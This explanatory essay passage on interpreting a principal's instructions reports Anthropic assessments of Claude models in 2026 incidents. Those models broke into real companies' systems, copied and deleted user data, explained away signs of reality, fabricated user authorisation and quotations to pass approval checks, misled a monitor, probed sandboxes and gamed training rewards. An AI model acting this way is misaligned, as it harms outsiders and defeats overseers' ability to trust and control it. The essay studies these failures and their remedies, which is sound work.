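To work out what a person wants, the machine needs *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It might assume, for example, that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the interpretation that a manager always picks the option that serves her worst. But people also repeat mistakes, and a machine that assumed all errors were random would misread the repeated ones as wants. If the manager forgot every year to renew a software licence, it might conclude that she wanted the licence to lapse.

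Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization are richer assumptions of the same kind. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where that person went wrong. A model trained on human writing probably absorbs them too, because that writing is full of people explaining each other's behaviour. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the model still has to assume that those explanations are mostly right.

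But people don't share all of their normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which choice was rational. Such assumptions can therefore exclude the absurd explanations and still leave several sensible ones.

Looking inside a person's head might help to choose between these. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think he will because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from the code which calculation she had made, provided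 we knew what the variables stood for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a kind of inner language, so on his view a perfect interpreter could in principle do the same with people. But even a complete record of the manager's thoughts would contain no decision about something she had never considered.

### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that all general rules have this *open texture*, meaning that they are easy to apply in most ordinary cases but uncertain in some others.

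Hart argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unformed. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet may not have considered how much quiet they would give up so that children could drive toy cars. When the question comes up, they have to choose, and their choice makes the original aim more definite. An interpreter who could read the lawmakers' minds as they passed the rule would not find the answer there.

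Some unforeseen cases still have a definite answer. The lawmakers may never have thought of ambulances, but they would immediately agree to let one in, and a perfect interpreter would know this. A case is open when people would have to weigh two of their aims against each other for the first time, or when their answer would depend on how someone described the case.

Hart's clear cases also depend on more than the meaning of a word. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in 1958 with the example of a working army truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out.

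An AI agent can face many more open cases as it becomes more capable, because it can do things its principal never had reason to consider. A weak agent can delete records, archive them or remove duplicates. A stronger one might be able to write to 40,000 inactive customers overnight to ask whether they want to keep their accounts, or replace their records with anonymous statistics that preserve the sales patterns. Nobody at the company could have done either before the audit, so the manager had no reason to think about whether "clear out" covers them.

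The number of open choices can therefore grow even as the agent comes to understand the manager better. If her wishes determine 95% of the choices an agent faces, an agent with 20 choices has one open choice and an agent with 200 has ten. Knowing her better would help the second agent get the other 190 right, but those ten would stay open because her wishes don't determine them.

### How skill affects hard cases

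Legal theorists disagree about whether a more skilled judge has fewer choices or more. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a more skilled judge would have fewer. He imagined a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman skill, learning and patience. Hercules looks for the principles that fit the existing law and give it the best moral justification, then decides each case by them.

One of Dworkin's examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The law on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. A judge who had read only the law on wills might have thought that the murderer had to inherit, or that the law left the question open. Dworkin accepted that two answers could be equally good,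 but thought this would be very rare in a developed legal system.

Hart thought that the law would sometimes not settle a case, even for an ideal judge. In those cases, the judge has to use discretion, much as a conscientious lawmaker would. A more skilled judge may choose more wisely, but is still making a choice rather than finding an answer already in the law.

In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986), the American legal theorist Duncan Kennedy imagines himself as a judge in a case where "the law" seems at first to conflict with "how-I-want-to-come-out". The judge works on the legal materials, for example by rereading precedents, redescribing the facts and looking for policies that would support an exception. After enough work, a rule that seemed to settle the case may look like one of several options. At other times the rule still seems to settle the case, and the judge can't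 know beforehand which will happen.

Hogan (2015) explains in *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation* that Kennedy requires any theory of legal interpretation to account for the experience of feeling both free and bound, and criticises the role Kennedy gives to this experience. Ribeiro (2024), in *A constitutional judge at work*, writes in the first person about a constitutional judge who has the same experience, so others evidently recognise it. But the experience is weak evidence about the law itself, because a judge may feel bound by a rule that a more inventive colleague could get round, or feel free only after accepting a bad argument.

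Dworkin and Kennedy could both be right about what skill does, because their judges use it differently. Dworkin's judge, Hercules, looks for the best answer, and greater skill helps him eliminate worse ones. Kennedy's judge starts with a preferred outcome and, with more skill, can more easily find legal support for it. An honest agent that reads all the manager's files is like Hercules, while one that wants to free storage is more like Kennedy's judge, though Kennedy's judge may be sincerely trying to do justice.

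If Kennedy is right that effort can unsettle interpretations that looked settled, AI agents that can easily make many attempts will be able to unsettle more of them than a human judge can.

### A principal who can answer

An agent can usually ask its principal, whereas judges often interpret laws whose authors are dead or were too numerous to have had a single intention. If the manager has never thought about writing to inactive customers, she can decide when the agent asks. Her answer doesn't have to reflect an earlier intention, because she has the authority to decide now. A court also has to rule on the case in front of it, while an agent can often leave the records alone until the manager replies.

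Hercules is therefore a poor model for an agent in one respect. He looks for the best moral justification of a legal system that belongs to everyone. The manager is entitled to an eccentric filing policy, and an agent that replaced it with a better justified one would no longer be following her instruction. The law of agency also puts her known intention first.

Asking the manager works less well when her answer depends on how the agent words the question. She might say yes to "Shall I remove 40,000 dormant accounts that could cause trouble in the audit?" and no to "Shall I permanently delete the data of 40,000 customers?" Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If the manager already had a settled view, we could say that one wording misled her. Otherwise there is no earlier intention to compare her answer with,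 and the agent partly determines that answer by choosing the wording.

An agent could have a reason to exploit this even if it only wants to give the manager what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can happen when the agent is slightly unsure which of her wants count. Suppose it is 95% confident that only her present wants count, and gives a 5% probability to the idea that any new wants it persuades her to adopt would count instead. Leaving her alone satisfies her wants to a level of 60 out of 100. Persuading her to want something easier would satisfy the new wants to a level of 100 and her present ones to a level of 58. The expected result of persuading her is

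0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 58 = 60.1

This is slightly better than 60, so the agent persuades her, although it thinks this probably makes her worse off.

A company could guard against leading questions by having someone other than the agent write the questions, or by requiring the agent to ask each important question in two different ways. If the manager's answers differ, the agent learns that she hasn't decided, which it would have missed by asking only once.

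### Wishes about how to resolve doubt

The manager can't answer a question about every record, but she may have general wishes about what the agent should do when it is unsure. A wish such as "when in doubt, keep the data" would settle what to do with the inactive accounts, even if she had never thought about them. On this view, a perfect interpreter might have no choices left, because it could follow her general wishes wherever she had no specific ones.

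General wishes can settle many of the cases that specific ones leave open. Suppose that her specific wishes settle 80% of cases, her rule for doubtful cases settles 80% of the rest, and a further rule settles 80% of what then remains. Only 0.8% of cases would still be open. But this calculation assumes that each rule works as well on the cases left open as on any others. If the same conflict between cost and data runs through all her wishes, each rule may fail on the same cases.

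Her rule for doubtful cases could also be vague. "Keep the data" doesn't settle whether keeping only anonymous statistics is enough. The rule may also conflict with another rule she accepts, such as not holding personal data without a good reason.

She could instead tell the agent to do whatever she would want if she knew all the facts and had thought the matter through. This covers every case, but what she would want may depend on how she thought it through. She might end up wanting to keep everything if she first heard from a customer who had lost years of order history, or to delete a great deal if she first heard from a lawyer about the risk of a data breach. Both could be careful ways of thinking it through, and she probably has no settled wish about which to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about people's judgements of their own rationality, which can change with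 their history and with how someone presents the issue.

A rule for doubtful cases can still be useful even if it doesn't settle every case. "Archive anything that I haven't clearly asked you to delete" leaves some uncertainty about "clearly", but a mistake usually wastes only some storage, and the manager can correct it later. This resembles Lewis's cautious option of relying only on what the best interpretations agree on. The rule works less well if the law requires the company to delete certain data by a fixed date, because then keeping a record can also do harm that is hard to undo.

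The company also has to decide who determines when the manager's wishes don't settle a case. If the agent may use its own judgement in unsettled cases, an agent trying to free storage has an incentive to find as many as it can. A reviewer who disagreed that a case was unsettled would need evidence that the manager had a definite intention, which may be hard to find. The company could remove this incentive by sending unsettled cases to the manager, or by using a default that frees no storage.

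## What successive models have done with doubtful instructions

An agent that decides which questions its principal left open can settle them in favour of continuing its task. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did this in 2026, during security exercises that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which models got into outsiders' systems, then compares how much successive models skew their reasoning towards convenient conclusions. It is the most direct evidence on whether that tendency grows with capability.

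In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's systems. The prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and it did not list the systems that belonged to the exercise. Whenever the model found something it could reach, it had to interpret its instructions to decide whether it was allowed to touch it.

Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they had done. They showed no sign of a hidden aim. An ordinary goal, finishing the task, seems to have biased their reasoning.

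Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

### A real company with nearly the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target without finding the answer. It then searched more widely and found a real company whose name was almost identical to that of the fictional one in the exercise. The model recognised that the website and its users were real, but it assumed that the company was taking part because the names nearly matched and it could reach the site from the exercise. It copied user data and deleted an account. The model made the same mistake about this company in three other runs of the exercise.

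To test how firmly the model held this view, Anthropic replayed the record up to various points and inserted questions. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, the model said yes in 75% of samples and was unsure in the rest. When then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorised. In one exchange, it first said there was a 95% probability that it was authorised, because taking part in the exercise was itself the authorisation. After the second question, it said that it should have stopped as soon as it realised the system was real.

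A specific question was therefore enough to make the model reject its own interpretation. But when Anthropic reran key moments without inserting a question, permission came up in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic also asked the model what the system was. On average, the model gave a 47% probability that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company. Under the earlier rule for when to ask, that 25% chance means the model should have asked if a mistake would be more than four times as bad as asking, and breaking into a stranger's system surely would be. Nobody was there to answer during the run, but the model could have left the company alone.

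In another experiment, Anthropic added information to the record and measured how often the model still acted against the company.

| Information added | Only read information | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's order forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

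Evidence about permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made little because the model already accepted this. Opus 4.5 had similarly stopped working around the airline's policy once the policy stated its purpose. Both models respected stated limits, but Opus 4.7 did not look for any when its instructions left the matter open.

### Evidence that the model explained away

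Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model's actions affected 15 outside systems, and it gained access to a real security company's live database. Throughout, its reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the other 27%.

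Some of this gap may be reasonable, because only the model, not the copies, had read that it had no internet access. Suppose it started with a 5% probability that the internet was real, and each sign of reality was ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs were independent, one sign would raise the probability to 34%, two to 84% and three to 98%. So the false statement in the prompt could excuse the first few mistakes, but hardly hundreds.

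The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible harm after it had chosen a plan. Shortly after the choice, it acknowledged real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. That figure was close to zero by the time it carried out the plan, though it partly recovered later.

Stronger evidence changed what the model said more than what it did. Anthropic edited the record at the point just before the model committed to its plan, making it clearer that the internet was real. The model then said the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. When told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

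Reminders quickly became less effective. When a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing in the record, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. That rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the message, and to 40% when three did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. A company that wants its agent to respect retention dates might therefore do better to repeat the rule just before each deletion than to state it once at the start of a long task.

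It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 was lying or rationalising sincerely. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, but they can produce false descriptions. Whether or not it was sincere, the model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors into treating the activity as permitted.

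An internal research model of roughly equal capability took more care, spending a long time testing whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while separate copies counted 66%. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted this bias when Anthropic pointed it out. It stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

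The research model had lost access to its assigned target and had no way to end the task. When Anthropic reran the record with an option to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between it treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise. These cases suggest that some agents stretch their instructions because they see no acceptable way to fail. The manager could reduce that pressure by telling the agent that "I could not finish this" is a satisfactory report.

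The behaviour also appeared when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Mythos 5 in a separate exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

### Biased reasoning in eleven models

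Four incidents can't establish a trend, especially as the models faced different situations. Anthropic therefore built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times on eleven of its models. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Reasoning scored high if, for example, it redefined a forbidden act so that the prohibition no longer covered it, or explained away signs that a target was real.

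| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven Opus and Sonnet models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | about 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 |

These scores mostly fall from the older models to the newer ones, whereas they should rise if capability by itself made reasoning more biased. Mythos Preview scored about half as high as the seven models in the first row, although Anthropic described a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores over Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1, which outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests of capability, had the lowest average.

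The fall was uneven. Mythos 5 scored well above the earlier Mythos Preview and the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though still a little below the seven Opus and Sonnet models. Capability is a poor explanation for this. Opus 5 scored less than half as high as Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards.

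Two further tests measured the models' behavior. In the first, Anthropic ran a simulated security exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, a model could not finish an ordinary technical task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in.

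| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did something severely harmful more than twice as often as any other model. The other results in the first column don't show the improvement seen in the biased-reasoning scores. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the best result came from Sonnet 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. A stronger model may see more ways to cause harm in an impossible exercise, as the premise about finding more readings would predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5 and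 caused severe harm less than half as often. In the second column, the newest models clearly did better.

When Anthropic placed newer models at the turning points of the original incidents, the results depended on the situation. Opus 5 always declined the step Mythos 5 had taken, but it almost always took the step the research model had taken, which the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns across the three incidents. The test is limited because it covers only one turn in the middle of another model's work, a point the tested model might never have reached by itself.

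The test results are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke misconduct, and in the security exercise an automated investigator tried to bring it out. A model did the grading, although people who reviewed individual records said the scores seemed accurate. All the models come from one developer, so they share much of their training, and the trend could be different in other developers' models.

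A more awkward problem is that the scenarios really were simulations. Whenever Mythos 5 caused severe harm in the security exercise, it had reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of those runs it dismissed the whole environment, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but took the people and organisations for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated. That conclusion was correct here, unlike in the original incidents, so the tests can't distinguish biased reasoning from sound inference.

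Anthropic's usual checks had not identified Mythos 5 as an exception, and at release the company reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. A model can behave well in thousands of ordinary scenarios and still go badly wrong in a kind of situation they don't cover.

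### What training changed

The best evidence about the cause comes from two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one with early examples of tasks that taught the model to respect limits, and the other without them. In one kind of task, Anthropic added a legitimate obstacle that made an ordinary task impossible, then rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The training of the version without these tasks also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

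The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. Anthropic now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic went back to a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. The half-trained model averaged about 5.2 on the biased-reasoning test. The new version averaged 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The new and released versions both started from the half-trained model, so their different training explains the gap between them better than capability does.

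Commercial pressure may also have shaped the second version, since users dislike unnecessary questions. A developer that penalises such questions may produce a model that settles doubts without asking. Anthropic removed the special tasks and added the penalty at the same time, so its comparison of the two versions can't show how much the penalty mattered.

Anthropic also searched training records for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. This is close to taking latitude through biased reasoning. A model sorted the flagged Mythos 5 episodes into eight kinds.

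| Form of reasoning | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|
| The tests won't check this | 42.1% |
| An invented excuse to give up | 18.6% |
| Guessing what the answer key contains | 15.5% |
| Finding a loophole | 12.7% |
| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% |
| Treating the situation as unreal | 0.5% |
| Justifying a breach after the fact | 0.1% |
| Arguing away a safety concern | 0.1% |

The largest category fits the earlier argument about checks. In one example, the model decided that an action technically broke the instructions but that only the final file would be graded. Loophole-finding, in which the model argued that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules, was less than a third as common. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of all Mythos 5 training episodes, depending on the stage. If each category's share of flagged episodes was the same at every stage, loophole-finding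 occurred in roughly one episode in 230 to 460.

These milder forms don't explain why Mythos 5 was exceptional. Late in training, the flagged rate was 2.0% for Mythos 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos 5.1 did far better on the biased-reasoning test. The rate did not rise during training in any of the five models Anthropic compared, so there is little sign that training consistently rewarded this kind of reasoning.

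The excuse that a situation was unreal may come more specifically from training, much of which takes place in simulated websites and applications, where the excuse is true. In one episode, Mythos 5 had access to a colleague's credit card and noted that using it might be financial misuse, but used it on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Across certain computer tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts this way in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training, compared with 0.022% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5's rate late in training was 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5's, yet Opus 5 scored much better on the biased-reasoning test. A habit learned in training may have contributed to the incident, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

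Faulty training tasks can also directly reward a model for ignoring limits. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes their safety tests, Anthropic reports that some computer tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, then rewarded it for guessing one. An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic had checked these environments with older models, which were not capable enough to find the openings. It has removed the faulty environments from later training.

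In this respect, greater capability makes the problem worse, because a stronger model finds flaws in its training tasks that a weaker one missed, and exploiting each one can train it to exploit others. The later fall in biased reasoning probably depended on Anthropic repairing tasks and adding better ones at least as fast as its models learned to exploit their flaws.

### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

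Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a skilled mountain guide. People hire a skilled guide to take them to more dangerous places, so the guide's extra caution and the extra danger tend to cancel out.

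A stronger model can do more damage than a weaker one even if it departs from its instructions less often, as some invented figures show. Suppose a weaker model departs from its instructions in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, and each departure takes an hour to repair. A stronger model departs in only 2, but people trust it with work where each departure takes 50 hours to repair. Over 10,000 tasks, repairs take 10 hours for the weaker model and 100 for the stronger one. In the terms used for the customer records, the stronger model takes latitude less often but has far more of it available.

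In one of Transformer's examples, a capable model filled a gap in its instructions. A user asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some code, which required deleting several files, but forgot to give it a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead. This was close to what the user wanted, and many people would accept it. But the missing tool could have been a deliberate limit, and the model's internal activity included a representation that researchers labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If that label is right, the model acted on a reading of its instructions that it represented as unacceptable. The case seems to come from an early version, and the final model appears to have behaved better.

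### Stated limits and claimed permission

A model that follows explicit constraints more reliably does not necessarily question claims of permission more. In an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than the company's earlier models. But it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify more readily than Opus 5, and about as readily as Mythos 5. It was also slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass a step that required human approval.

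Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model overstated what a user had authorised. In one, the user had written only "post". A second agent, working under Fable 5.1, refused to publish a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with a message in the user's name, saying that the user had personally written the review and wanted it published. An automated check blocked the attempt. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written.

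Fable 5.1 went further than Opus 4.7 by fabricating evidence of permission, where Opus 4.7 had only inferred a permission that nobody gave. In the customer records example, this would be like inventing an email in which the manager asked for the inactive accounts to be deleted, rather than arguing that she must have wanted it. The email would be a lie that a reviewer could check against the records.

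The monitoring flagged such attempts to work around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a million completions could include up to 100 such attempts. Anthropic found no sign that the model had an independent goal, so it considers the model overeager to finish its tasks. Anthropic also thinks Fable 5.1 probably works around restrictions less often than Mythos 5, but may distort users' wishes slightly more when it passes them on to other agents.

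A weakness of the audit is that Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the judge and as one of the two investigators, even though that model's reasoning had been the most troubling in the incidents. A model that accepts convenient arguments in its own work may also accept them when it judges another model's.

Reports on newer models give no clear sign of further improvement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 was still low, but noted that the model was better at acting covertly. The evidence already described on other developers' models is also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, and in *AgentAbstain*, which included Google's models, some newer generations did better than their predecessors and others did worse.

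### Written rules for reading instructions

Developers also give their models written guidance on interpretation. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the aims behind them. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording, and to weigh the drawbacks of guessing wrong against those of asking a question.

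Both documents therefore favour the most plausible reading of an instruction over the most convenient one a model could defend. Neither can remove the need for judgement, because a model also has to interpret the guidance. A model biased towards finishing its task could conclude that asking the user would be too literal, or that the user's aims obviously include whatever it was about to do.

The constitution also addresses Mythos 5's excuse that it was in a simulation. It asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and adds that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Under this guidance, Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation should not have decided its actions once it had reason to doubt that belief. In one rerun, it admitted that it might be looking at the real internet, then wrote "proceeding regardless". A model in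 a security exercise still has to attack the practice target, so the guidance can't mean treating every system as off limits.

Measuring how well models follow such guidance is difficult. Anthropic's audit scores actions that clearly violate the letter or spirit of the constitution, which are the easy cases. Tests with incomplete instructions come closer to measuring how models handle doubt. In *AM-Bench*, the OpenAI models did best with complete instructions and worst with incomplete ones, so giving a model sensible written advice does not ensure that the model acts on it.

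Models may also follow the guidance differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

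The effect could bias test results in either direction. If a model behaves well because it expects to be graded, the fall in biased reasoning would look larger than it is. But a model that behaves badly because nothing in a simulation seems to matter, as Mythos 5 apparently did, would look worse in tests than in ordinary work, unless it mistook ordinary work for a simulation and behaved badly there too.
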